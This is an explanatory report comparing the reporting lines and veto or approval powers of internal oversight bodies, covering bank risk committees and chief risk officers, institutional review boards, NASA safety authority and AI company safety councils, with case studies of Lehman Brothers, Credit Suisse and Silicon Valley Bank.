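# Reporting Lines and Veto Rights of Internal Oversight Bodies: Banks, Research Ethics, Safety Engineering and AI Companies

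## What are reporting lines and veto rights, and how is their effect judged?

An internal oversight body is a committee, board or officer inside an organisation whose job is to check the decisions of the people running its activities. Its reporting line is the person or body that it answers to and that appoints, pays and can remove its members. A veto right is the power to stop an activity that would otherwise go ahead. A senior reporting line and a veto right do not always go together. A safety committee can report to a company's most senior directors without having the power to stop anything. In some organisations, an engineer well down the hierarchy can delay a rocket launch by refusing to sign.

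This report covers four kinds of internal oversight body. A bank's risk committee is a group of directors who monitor how much risk the bank takes. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires the largest US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) to have an independent committee with risk management as its "sole and exclusive function". An institutional review board (IRB), usually at a university or hospital, reviews studies on human subjects before they begin. HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the US federal rule, requires an IRB to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no other tie to the institution.

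Safety review boards and officers judge whether a spacecraft, submarine or reactor is fit to operate. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe its version as independent oversight of programs by selected individuals. NASA adopted this system after the inquiry into the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia. Safety councils at AI companies are the newest kind of oversight body and the least uniform, with some made up of employees and others of directors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the safety policies of 12 AI companies and found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three.

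### Management, the board and its committees

Management means the chief executive and the executives below, who run the organisation day to day. The board is the group of directors who appoint and supervise management and carry final legal responsibility. Directors meet from time to time, and many have other jobs. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that publishes principles of corporate governance, expects the board to select the chief executive, monitor how the top executives perform and replace them when necessary. Some countries split the work between a supervisory board with no executives and a management board made up of executives only. Elsewhere, executives and outsiders sit on a single board, and the outsiders are called non-executive directors.

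A board committee is a smaller group of directors who examine one subject, such as audit, pay or risk, in more depth than the full board has time to. Committees usually monitor and advise. The OECD holds that the whole board remains fully responsible for decisions unless the law provides otherwise. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), guidelines from the international body of bank supervisors, accordingly makes the risk committee responsible for "advising the board" on how much risk to accept. So a risk committee may itself be an advisory body, but its advice reaches people who can dismiss the chief executive, which an ordinary staff committee cannot count on.

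Non-executive directors do not typically have the information that managers have, as the OECD notes, and much of what they know about a risky project comes from the people who want to go ahead with it. This is one reason to have a separate overseer with a reporting line to the board.

Institutional review boards and safety review boards are oversight bodies, not boards in the corporate sense. In this report, "the board" on its own always means the directors.

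### Six features for comparing oversight bodies

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) covers the choices a company faces when it sets up such a board, from voting rules to travel expenses. Six features, most of them covered in that paper, most directly affect whether an oversight body can change a launch decision. A launch decision here means a decision to release a product, start a study, fly a mission or put an AI model into use.

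1. Whom the body answers to. This can be management, the board, or both at once, an arrangement known as dual reporting. One US banking rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires it: the chief risk officer, the executive in charge of measuring and limiting risk, must report directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive. The Basel Committee wants that officer to report directly to the board or its risk committee, and to be able to meet them with no executive directors in the room.

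2. Who appoints, pays and removes its members. An overseer whose job depends on the people under review has an obvious reason to go easy on them. Under the Basel Committee's guidelines the board or its risk committee approves the chief risk officer's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget, and the bank discloses any removal publicly. Schuett and colleagues would bar a company from removing members of an ethics board over the substance of their decisions. They also point to money as a lever. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, through a trust and several years in advance, so an unwelcome ruling does not put next year's budget at risk.

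3. Whether it advises, approves or vetoes. These powers differ most when the body says nothing, as the invented launch below illustrates.

4. What triggers its review, and what lies outside its scope. IRBs have strong powers over the studies that reach them, yet the HHS text exempts whole categories, including many anonymous surveys of adults. It also tells IRBs to leave aside the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, for instance on public policy.

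5. Who can override it, and whether an override must leave a record. An override is a decision by someone higher up to proceed despite the body's objection. At NASA, which since 2020 has used the term "Formal Dissent" in its governance handbook (NASA (2023)), a disagreement can travel upwards. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) describes how a dissenter asks higher-level management to review a decision. The Basel Committee asks bank boards to keep records that include dissenting opinions and to show them to the supervisor on request. A manager who has to sign a written override takes on more personal risk than one who can settle the matter with a phone call.

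6. What information and staff it has. Companies can withhold material from an ethics board, deliver it late or bury it in long documents, as Schuett and colleagues warn. Time matters too. The former ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, had two official meetings a year.

Most of this is visible in charters, regulations and contracts, which together set out a body's formal authority, meaning what the written rules allow it to decide. Its actual influence is the difference it makes to what the organisation does, including changes people make because they expect its review. A body can have extensive formal authority and very little influence, or the reverse.

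### One launch under three kinds of power

A hypothetical company sells software to hospitals. Its developers have written a program that suggests drug doses, and management wants to release it on 1 June. A five-person safety body looks at the test results in May and finds that the program sometimes doubles the dose for small children. What happens next depends on the body's powers.

An advisory body makes recommendations that the decision-maker is free to reject. A body with a veto can stop a launch, but the launch goes ahead if the body does nothing. If a body has an approval right, the launch cannot start until the body approves it.

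| Situation | Advisory body | Body with a veto | Body with an approval right |
|---|---|---|---|
| It objects | The chief executive may launch anyway | The launch stops unless someone overrides the veto | The launch cannot start unless someone overrides the refusal |
| Someone higher up overrules it | The launch goes ahead, with no special step | The launch goes ahead if the rules permit an override | The same, but some rules permit no override |
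| It stays silent | The launch goes ahead | The launch goes ahead | The launch waits |
| Nobody tells it | The launch goes ahead | The launch goes ahead and the veto goes unused | The launch breaks the rules, provided the product was within the body's scope |

If an advisory body objects to a program's release, the chief executive can read its memo and release the program anyway without breaking any rule. The members still have some leverage. Schuett and colleagues mention publishing the advice and threatening to resign, and employees may threaten to leave as well. These actions work through embarrassment or the loss of staff, so their effect depends on how much the company minds either.

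When an oversight body uses a veto or withholds a required approval, management has to fix the fault, drop the product or find someone entitled to overrule the body. Sometimes nobody inside the organisation can overrule it. Under the HHS text, a university's officials may reject a study that its IRB has approved, but they may not approve one that the IRB has not. Other designs allow an override. Schuett and colleagues suggest, as one option, a contract that lets a company's directors override an external ethics board if they reach the same voting majority as that board did.

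A veto and an approval right have different effects when the oversight body doesn't decide in time. Suppose the five members are busy in May and reach no decision by the end of the month. If they have a veto, they lose their chance to block the launch, but if the launch needs their approval, the product team misses its launch date. An approval right therefore gives the team a reason to hand over its test results early and in readable form.

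US drug regulation uses both rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), a company's application to test a new drug in people takes effect 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives it, unless the agency imposes a hold. A company ordinarily needs the agency's approval before selling a drug, though the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* rules exempt drugs under trial from this requirement. The agency is an outside regulator, but the rules work the same way for an internal overseer.

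If the developers label the dosing program a minor update and nobody informs the safety body, a veto is useless unless a separate rule requires the developers to notify the body. An approval right works better, because the missing signature is evidence of a breach that an auditor or a release engineer can look for. But even an approval right fails if the developers decide what counts as minor. Something like this happened to Axon's ethics board in 2022. The company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned, as Schuett and colleagues recount.

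Bank supervisors have reason to doubt that an approval right is always better than a veto, because a chief risk officer who sits on the committee that approves loans may later have to criticise a loan he or she helped to approve. The Basel Committee reports that some banks have found it better practice to give the officer only a veto. In the hospital example, the reputations of the five people who signed off the dosing program depend partly on it, so they may be slower to raise the alarm when odd prescriptions appear in July.

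Different people can also hold the power to approve and the power to refuse. The HHS text allows a single experienced reviewer to approve certain low-risk studies on the IRB's behalf, but only the IRB itself can disapprove them, at a convened meeting. An oversight body can instead require changes before approval. Much of its effect may come through such changes, which a count of refusals leaves out.

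### Why counting vetoes misleads

The number of times an oversight body has said no can be a misleading measure of its strength. In an invented example, two companies each plan 100 launches, of which 20 have a serious flaw. At the first company, the body is well informed, and product teams know what its reviewers will look for, so they repair 15 of the flawed products before the formal review. The body then catches 80% of the remaining five, which is four. At the second company, the body is poorly informed and the teams repair nothing in advance. It catches 20% of the 20 flawed products, which is also four.

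| | Well-informed body | Poorly informed body |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed launches planned | 20 | 20 |
| Repaired before the formal review | 15 | 0 |
| Flawed launches that reach the body | 5 | 20 |
| Share of those it catches | 80% | 20% |
| Vetoes | 4 | 4 |
| Flawed launches prevented | 19 | 4 |
| Flawed launches that go ahead | 1 | 16 |

Each body issues four vetoes, and each company launches 96 products. The first company's 96 include one seriously flawed product, and the second company's include 16.

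The general form is short. Let *F* be the number of flawed launches planned, *x* the number that teams repair because of the coming review, and *c* the share of the rest that the body catches. Then

vetoes = *c*(*F* − *x*)

flawed launches prevented = *x* + *c*(*F* − *x*)

An outsider who sees four vetoes knows only the second term of the second equation. With *F* at 20, four vetoes are compatible with any *x* from 0 to 16, so the number of flawed launches prevented could be anywhere from 4 to 20. Zero vetoes are even harder to interpret. If the first company's teams learned to repair all 20 flaws in advance, its oversight body would record no vetoes, the same as a body that never met.

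The example generously assumes that neither body ever vetoes a sound product and that nobody overrides a veto. It also credits the first body with all 15 early repairs. If the teams would have made 10 of those repairs anyway, the company would have launched 10 flawed products without the body instead of one, and the body's contribution falls from 19 prevented launches to 9. Finding out what people would have done without a review is the hardest part of judging any oversight body.

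Political scientists faced this problem when studying the US president's veto. In *The Presidential Veto*, Cameron separates the power to veto from actual vetoes. Congress may change a bill to avoid a veto, so the power can shape laws even when the president doesn't use it. In Cameron's theory, vetoes occur mostly when Congress misjudges what the president will accept, or when both sides gamble on the outcome of an override vote. Between 1945 and 1992, presidents vetoed only about 2% of the bills Congress passed. For very important bills when the other party controlled Congress, the rate reached 20%, and veto threats were very common and often won concessions.

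A plain count also gives every veto the same weight. In June 1947 President Truman vetoed both the Taft–Hartley Act, one of the most important labour laws of the century, and a bill for the relief of one child's legal guardian. Congress overrode the first veto within days and left the second unchallenged, so a count of successful vetoes would include only the guardian's bill. The comparison with companies is limited because Congress and the president are separately elected rivals, while a safety body has the same employer as the teams it reviews. But people adjust proposals in advance for much the same reason in both settings.

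*What Do Boards Really Do?*, by Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, examines the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The directors did more than approve management's proposals, though they voted against the chief executive only 3.3% of the time and received a single option on 99% of issues. They asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues and took an initiative of their own on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of those two things or declined to vote with the chief executive.

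Directors may have rarely disagreed because they were passive, or because chief executives brought only proposals that they already knew would pass. The second explanation has some support, since chief executives won consent less often from larger boards. The two researchers suggest that this may be because it is harder to get agreement from a larger group before the meeting. The study covers only state-controlled companies in one country, and it concerns whole boards rather than specialised safety bodies, but it is still a good reason to distrust voting records taken alone.

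### Kinds of evidence

If vetoes are a poor measure of an oversight body's effect, that effect has to be judged from other kinds of evidence, each of which misses different things.

Statistical studies compare many organisations, some with a given arrangement and some without it. They can show whether the arrangement tends to go with better outcomes, but that does not establish that it causes them. A cautious bank, for example, may both appoint a powerful risk officer and make safer loans, without the officer having made the loans safer. These studies also need the arrangement to vary between cases. Cameron complains that nobody can directly measure the effect of the president's veto power, because there has never been a president without it. A similar problem arises with IRBs, since all those under the federal rule hold the same approval right.

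Official inquiries, such as the one into the Columbia accident, examine a single decision in detail. Investigators can often obtain internal documents and interview everyone involved, so an inquiry is the best source on who knew what and who could have blocked the decision. But inquiries usually follow disasters and rarely cover a review panel that prevented one, so this evidence leans towards failures. Investigators who know the outcome may also find the warnings clearer than they were at the time.

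Sworn testimony, in court or before a legislature, carries a penalty for lying, and opposing lawyers may test it. It is strong evidence on particular facts, such as whether an executive told the directors about a safety review before a release. But witnesses have interests to protect and imperfect memories, and they mostly answer only the questions they are asked.

Company statements include charters, published safety policies and blog posts. They are often the best source on an oversight body's formal authority, because the company wrote the rules, but they are much weaker evidence of its influence. For example, Schuett and colleagues write that an internal review committee at the AI company DeepMind played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Their source is DeepMind's own account, which may well be right, but a company has a strong incentive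 to describe its overseers as important.

Press reports are often the only account of a dispute inside a private company, and they appear years before any inquiry or trial. Many rely on unnamed sources, who may well have lost the argument. A report deserves more weight when it quotes internal documents, or when several outlets establish the same facts through different sources. Reporters and researchers can still miss a lot from outside. The minutes that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read show that directors had clearly forced out at least two of the four chief executives who left during the period, though nothing in the public record indicated this.

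## What can a bank's risk committee stop?

A bank's risk committee can refuse to approve a policy or raise a limit, but it seldom rules on individual loans or trades. Large banks make thousands of these a day, and a committee of directors that meets every few weeks could not review each one. So the committee decides in advance how much risk the bank may take, and relies on staff to notice when someone takes more.

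### The powers of the committee and the risk officer

The main US rule is the Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), which applies to bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. The committee approves the company's risk policies and reviews them periodically. It must meet at least quarterly and keep full records, including records of its risk decisions. At least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The chair must be an independent director who has not worked for the company in the past three years.

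The chief risk officer oversees the setting of risk limits across the company, monitors whether the business keeps to them, and reports to the committee at least quarterly. Dual reporting also applies to companies with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, under a parallel section of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule does not explicitly give the officer or the committee power to stop a transaction, and it does not specify who hires and fires the officer.

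The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, sets standards for large ones that fill that second gap. Like the Basel Committee, the OCC (2023) expects the board or its risk committee to approve every decision to appoint or remove the chief risk officer, and to approve the officer's pay each year. No executive who runs a profit-making unit may oversee the risk staff.

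The OCC standards also require risk staff to tell both the chief executive and the board or its risk committee when they disagree significantly with a business unit about a risk. If the disagreement is with the chief executive, they report it to the directors. This duty to inform is weaker than a veto. Unless the bank's own policies require it to stop, the business unit can carry on until someone senior steps in.

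Some banks give the risk officer a veto. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on Internal Governance* (2021) allow one over decisions taken below board level, such as granting a loan or setting a limit. The bank must define the veto's scope and explain how others can appeal it. The directors keep the final say, but they may well never hear of a dispute that nobody appeals.

### How a bank sets, breaches and waives a limit

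For example, a bank's directors might be willing to lose at most $500 million in a severe market fall, with up to $40 million of that allotted to its corporate bond desk.

1. Setting the limit. The risk staff draft a written framework, and the board or its risk committee approves it. The directors also approve the bank's risk appetite, meaning the total amount and the kinds of risk it will accept. Executives then divide the total among business units, using authority that the board has delegated to them. The committee sees the $500 million and may never see the $40 million.

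2. Breaching it. One Tuesday the desk's estimated loss rises from $36 million to $52 million. A trader may have bought too many bonds, or the market may have become more volatile while everyone on the desk sat still. Banks often treat the first kind of breach more severely, although the possible loss is the same.

3. Escalating it. The risk staff tell the head of the desk and their own managers. How much further the news travels depends on the size of the breach. The OCC standards call for written procedures on when and how to inform others in the bank, and the OCC itself. An excess of $12 million on one desk may go no higher than the head of trading, but if the whole bank passed $500 million, the risk committee should hear of it quickly.

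4. Resolving or waiving it. The desk can sell bonds until it is back under $40 million. Alternatively, someone with the authority can grant a waiver, which is permission to stay above the limit, preferably until a fixed date. That person may also raise the limit for good. A waiver of the $500 million limit would normally need the directors' consent, while an executive could waive the desk's own limit.

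A limit combines two of the powers that oversight bodies can have. The desk needs consent only above $40 million, so if nobody responds, its trades are allowed below that figure and blocked above it, at least on paper. Whoever can grant the waiver holds the real power. If that is the head of trading, whose bonus depends on the desk's profits, the limit barely constrains the desk.

The $52 million is a model's estimate, and a new assumption about how bond prices move could lower it to $38 million overnight. The breach would then disappear without the bank selling any bonds. A risk committee therefore gives up part of its power if it approves limits but lets the people it constrains control the model.

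### How a bank approves a new product

New products go through a separate process, in which staff often have something closer to a true right to approve them. A business unit writes a proposal describing the customers, the expected volume and the possible losses. Specialists in risk, law, compliance and technology review it, and a committee of managers then approves the product, rejects it or attaches conditions. A common condition is a cap on early sales, followed by a second review once the bank has some results.

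The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), which are still current, call for risk staff to take part in this process and for a bank to delay a product if it can't yet manage the risks. The directors' risk committee typically gets involved only if the product needs a higher limit or falls outside the bank's risk appetite. Otherwise, it reads about the launch in a quarterly report.

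The European guidelines let risk staff require that a change to an existing product go through the full process. This makes it harder for a business unit to pass off a new loan as a minor variation on an old one.

### Do stronger risk officers and committees make banks safer?

Most studies of the 2007–2009 financial crisis found that banks with powerful risk officers did better. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored just over 70 large US bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management. A company scored higher if its chief risk officer was an executive, ranked among its five best-paid people and earned nearly as much as the chief executive. It also scored higher if its risk committee had experienced members and met often.

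The study's main measure of danger was tail risk, calculated as the average return on a company's shares over their worst 5% of trading days in a year. Companies that scored well before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next. But the score combines the officer's status with the committee's activity, so the results give little evidence of which one matters.

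*Financial Regulation and Securitization* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) compared US mortgages to borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620. Lenders could sell the loans just above 620 to investors more easily, so they had less reason to check those borrowers. Those loans defaulted more often despite the slightly better scores. The difference in defaults was smaller at lenders whose risk manager earned more relative to the other top executives.

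This design is stronger than a simple comparison of lenders. Borrowers just above and just below 620 are nearly identical, so the difference in their defaults is a fairly clean measure of careless lending. But each lender chose how much to pay its risk managers, so the effect of that pay is harder to isolate.

*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) is the study most directly relevant to reporting lines. US banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity during 2007 and 2008 than those whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive or another manager. More familiar signs of good governance, such as a high share of independent directors, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results.

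This is decent evidence that the reporting line is associated with better outcomes, but it covers one crisis in one country and measures outcomes only for shareholders. It also does not test the current US rule, which requires officers to report to both the board and management, because it compares officers who reported to the board with officers who reported to management.

A deeper problem with all three studies is that banks chose their own arrangements. Suppose ten cautious banks each lose 2% of their loans in a crisis and ten bold banks each lose 6%, whatever their risk officers do. If eight of the cautious banks and two of the bold ones have strong officers, banks with strong officers lose 2.8% on average and the rest lose 5.2%, so the officers look very effective even though they made no difference.

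Causation could also run backwards. Banks that already plan to avoid risky mortgages may appoint strict risk officers because they give up little by doing so. The bias can go the other way if banks appoint powerful officers after heavy losses, while they still hold many bad loans. Ellul and Yerramilli use last year's score to predict this year's risk, but this helps only a little because a bank's caution tends to last for years. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2012), in *This Time Is the Same*, found that banks whose shares did badly in the 1998 crisis tended to do badly again a decade later.

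Under rules that followed from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, listed US bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets had to have a risk committee, and companies above $50 billion had to have a chief risk officer. Some companies already had them and others had to add them, which let Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues compare how risk changed in the two groups in *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*. They found no sign that adding either a committee or an officer reduced risk.

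*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result. Many large, complex banks had set up a committee before the law required one, and on average their risk did not fall afterwards. The paper's theory is that a good committee helps a bank take the amount of risk that suits its shareholders. That amount may be higher than before, because a bank that understands its risks better can accept more of them, so under this theory the result does not mean the committees failed.

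These null results are the best evidence on whether merely having a committee or a risk officer makes a bank safer, but they are less informative about strong committees and officers. A bank that appoints a risk officer only because the law requires it may give the job to someone junior and change nothing else, whereas the earlier studies measured the officer's pay, rank and reporting line. The years after 2010 were also fairly calm, so there were few disasters for a good committee to prevent. The new law also introduced stress tests and other rules at about the same time, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one change.

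The two sets of findings are compatible if having a risk officer makes a difference only when the officer has high standing. That seems the most likely reading, but nobody has assigned powerful risk officers to banks at random, so the banks' own caution may still explain much of the earlier results.

### Lehman Brothers, Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank

Inquiries into three collapses and near-collapses show in more detail what happens to a limit when it blocks profitable business.

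Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, went bankrupt in September 2008. The *Report of the Examiner* (2010), Anton Valukas's investigation of the collapse for the bankruptcy court, describes how executives treated the bank's risk limits as guidelines. Lehman had limits for the whole firm, for individual businesses and for single transactions. In 2007 it exceeded its limit on commercial property by about 70% and its limit on leveraged loans, which mostly finance company takeovers, by about 100%. Executives also set aside the single-transaction limit for the takeover loans.

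As Lehman took on more risk, its management raised the firm-wide risk limit from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion for 2007, and then to $4 billion for 2008. The chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, had objected to some of the growth, and in 2007 Lehman moved her to a job in government relations. The finance chief took over risk management. The board's finance and risk committee met only twice a year.

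Valukas did not find grounds for a strong legal claim that the directors had failed in their general duty to monitor the company. But his evidence suggests that risk limits do not restrain anyone by themselves, since Lehman measured its risk, noticed that it had exceeded its limits and went ahead. If the risk officer had held a veto that only the directors could override, the executives would at least have had to ask the directors before going ahead.

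At Credit Suisse the problem was lower in the organization. In March 2021 the Swiss bank lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos Capital Management, an investment firm that had borrowed heavily to bet on a few shares, could not pay what it owed. The bank's directors commissioned the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate, and the firm's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) traces the warnings month by month. The bank had set a $20 million limit on its potential exposure, which was its estimate of what it might lose if Archegos defaulted. During 2020 that estimate passed $500 million.

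The staff responsible for Archegos knew about the breach. A committee of senior business and risk managers discussed the client in September 2020 and did not discuss it again until March 2021. Meanwhile, the business unit kept negotiating for more collateral, money Archegos would provide as security, but did not insist on it. In the weeks before the default, Credit Suisse paid Archegos about $2.4 billion as the value of Archegos's bets rose. The bank had earned about $17.5 million from this client in 2020.

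Paul, Weiss found no fraud and blamed a failure of management and controls in the investment bank. Staff did not report the problem to the bank's most senior executives, so neither they nor the directors had a reason to intervene. Moving the chief risk officer's reporting line would have made little difference, because the warning never reached that officer. An automatic rule might have helped, for example one that stopped new trades once a client had exceeded its limit for 30 days.

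The report deserves some caution because the directors commissioned it and it places most of the blame on people below them. But the bank published it in full, including details that embarrassed nearly everyone involved, and its account of the sequence of breaches comes from internal records.

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023, a day after its customers withdrew more than $40 billion. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. It also had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, even though Federal Reserve rules required its holding company to have one. The Fed's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) criticises the directors, the managers and the Fed's own supervisors.

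The vacancy probably wasn't the main cause, although it is the best-known part of the story. The bank had bought most of the bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it still had a risk officer, and it had breached its internal limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In 2022 managers dealt with a breach by assuming that customers would leave their deposits in the bank for longer, which brought the measured risk back within the limit without changing the bank's bond holdings.

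A risk officer in post that year might have challenged the assumption or pressed the bank to sell bonds before losses grew, but nobody can know. The review also notes that senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and not on any measure of risk, which gave them a reason to resist such advice from anyone.

These three inquiries establish that a bank with limits, a risk officer and a committee can detect a breach and still do nothing about it for months. They can't show how often limits work, because they examined only failures.

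### Weaker backing from US supervisors

A risk committee's influence depends partly on bank supervisors. If examiners criticise a bank's risk management, the directors get information that did not come from their own executives, and the risk officer gets outside support. US agencies cut back on this kind of criticism in 2025 and 2026.

Bank examiners' usual tool is the "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a formal notice that a bank must correct a problem. In *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026), who head the Fed's supervision division, told examiners not to give excessive attention to procedures and documents that pose no material risk. An MRA about safety now requires a "significant probability of significant harm" to a bank's finances, or significant harm that has already happened. For lesser problems, examiners can make a non-binding observation.

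The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* lists 457 MRAs and more urgent equivalents outstanding at large institutions at the end of 2025. In February 2026 the Fed began reviewing all those that concerned safety and soundness, and closing or downgrading the ones that did not meet the new standard.

In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted a similar rule for the banks they supervise. Under the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners can issue an MRA only for a breach of banking law, or for imprudent conduct that has caused material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to. Managers need not show the board examiners' informal observations. The rule also ended the FDIC's "matters requiring board attention" notices, according to Morgan Lewis' *OCC FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards*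 (2026). Directors will therefore hear less about examiners' concerns over weak risk management unless managers choose to pass them on.

The Fed also changed how it rates large banks on capital, liquidity and governance. A bank needs "well-managed" status to expand freely, and it used to lose that status if it was rated deficient in any one of these areas. Since January 2026, a bank can have one slightly deficient rating and keep the status. About 80% of large banks now qualify, up from around 60% in 2025 and under 40% in 2024, according to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*. The rise from 2024 to 2025 came before the new rule took effect, so the rule can't explain all of the increase.

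Silicon Valley Bank would have counted as well-managed under the 2026 definition months before it failed, because in 2022 the Fed rated its governance slightly deficient but its capital and liquidity acceptable. Examiners could still have made a formal finding about its missing risk officer, because the vacancy broke a rule. If the bank had had a risk officer whom the executives ignored, that would not have broken a rule, and examiners would have had to show that serious financial harm was likely before making a finding.

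Supporters of the changes can cite the same bank, which failed despite having 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. The OCC (2025) cites congressional testimony from 2023 that examiners had focused on processes at the expense of banks' financial condition. That criticism has some merit, since the bank's accounts showed its interest-rate risk. But the processes included the limits and models that should have prompted managers to act on that risk, so examiners who look only at the finances may notice the problem later.

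The formal requirements have changed less than their enforcement. No rulemaking in the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments* for the six months to May 2026 changed the requirement to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer with two reporting lines. The OCC has proposed raising the asset threshold for its stricter standards from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight. It also asked whether to abolish the standards. In late August 2026, the standards still used the $50 billion threshold. If the OCC adopts the proposal, it will no longer explicitly expect 30 of the banks to require directors' approval for removing a chief risk officer, though any of them could keep that requirement voluntarily.

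## How do review boards for human research stop a study?

A study within the scope of an institutional review board (IRB) cannot lawfully begin until the IRB approves it. Most bank risk committees lack this power. Once a clinical trial is running, a separate data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) often watches the results. The DSMB can usually only advise, but trials do stop when it recommends stopping.

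### The IRB's right to approve and its power to suspend

Under section 46.109 of the US Common Rule, an institutional review board (IRB) can approve a study, require changes or disapprove it. For all but certain low-risk studies, the HHS text requires the IRB to vote at a meeting where most members are present, including at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific. A majority of those present must vote in favour, so if 12 members attend and six vote yes, the study does not go ahead. An IRB that disapproves a study must give the researcher its reasons in writing and a chance to respond.

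The response goes back to the same IRB. The rule creates no higher body to hear an appeal, and section 46.112 keeps the institution's officials from overruling a refusal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an identical provision, eCFR's *Review by institution*, for the trials it regulates, including many that companies fund.

The head of a federal agency may override the board from outside the institution by waiving the Common Rule for a particular study or class of studies. The agency head ordinarily has to publish a notice explaining why, which makes a waiver far more visible than private pressure from a dean.

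Section 46.113 lets an IRB suspend or terminate its approval after a study has begun if the researchers are not following the IRB's requirements or if participants have suffered unexpected serious harm. The IRB must promptly report its reasons to the researcher, the institution and the federal agency. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Organization Policy on Suspension or Termination of IRB Approved Research* (2025) also gives an IRB chair and a senior official the power to suspend approval, so an urgent case does not have to wait for a meeting.

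An IRB can use its power to suspend a study only if it learns of a problem. It reviews riskier studies at least once a year, but between reviews it depends largely on what researchers report. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes a man who died in 2002 in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug. He had spent 22 days under the researchers' care with fever, a rapid heartbeat and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of these effects, but the IRB had not made sure that participants knew about them. The FDA later found that the IRB had not supervised the trial adequately.

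### Who IRBs answer to

A university that wants federal research money must promise in writing to follow the Common Rule. The person who signs, usually called the institutional official, is often the vice-president for research, and the IRB typically reports to that person. The HHS text of the rule requires the institution to give its IRB enough staff and a place to meet, and it bars members from voting on projects in which they have a conflicting interest. It does not specify who appoints, pays or removes the members.

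An IRB therefore has a very strong formal power but a fairly weak reporting line. An official who dislikes an IRB's decisions cannot approve the studies it refused, but may be able to replace its chair. The chief risk officer of a large US bank is often in the opposite position, hard to remove but without a veto.

Some IRBs are commercial firms that review studies for a fee. Most are still at universities, and these reviewed most research on certain experimental drugs from 2012 to 2020, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). The three senators who requested that report criticised private equity firms' purchases of IRBs and the resulting conflicts of interest (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight*, 2023).

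A commercial IRB earns money from the companies whose studies it reviews, and a customer who finds it too strict can go elsewhere. The Common Rule requires approval from "an IRB" and does not forbid researchers from trying a second one after a refusal. University IRBs also have a conflict of interest, because their universities want research grants, but a professor usually can't choose which IRB reviews a study.

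The choice of IRB has mattered more since January 2020, when most federally funded studies at more than one US institution had to start using a single IRB for all their sites. The funding agency must accept the choice. Before then, a strict IRB at one hospital could keep a study out of that hospital only. Now the chosen IRB can block the study at every site or, if it is lenient, approve it for all of them, although each institution may still decline to take part.

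### What IRBs do not review

The Common Rule exempts much more than anonymous surveys. Its definition of research excludes journalism, public health surveillance, criminal investigations and authorised national security operations. It also exempts many government studies of public benefit programmes, such as an experiment with different ways of paying welfare.

A larger gap is that research can fall outside both sets of rules if it has no federal funding and does not involve an FDA-regulated product. Companies that experiment on users of their own software are often in this position, and surgeons occasionally are too. GAO investigators set up a fake IRB, and a real company asked it to approve a new clinic for a trial involving invasive surgery. Kutz notes that the fake IRB could have approved the clinic without registering with any federal agency, because the trial was private and involved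 no FDA-regulated product.

### How often IRBs refuse, demand changes or delay

No national count of IRB decisions exists, so the best figures come from researchers who submitted one study to many IRBs. In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), Green, Lowery and colleagues report seeking approval for the same low-risk study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. One site exempted the study from review, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky.

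About 76% of the sites sent the application back at least once, but only 12% required a substantive change. Most of the rest wanted different wording in the consent form. Approval took 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286. Two sites insisted on changes that, in the researchers' view, increased the risk to participants.

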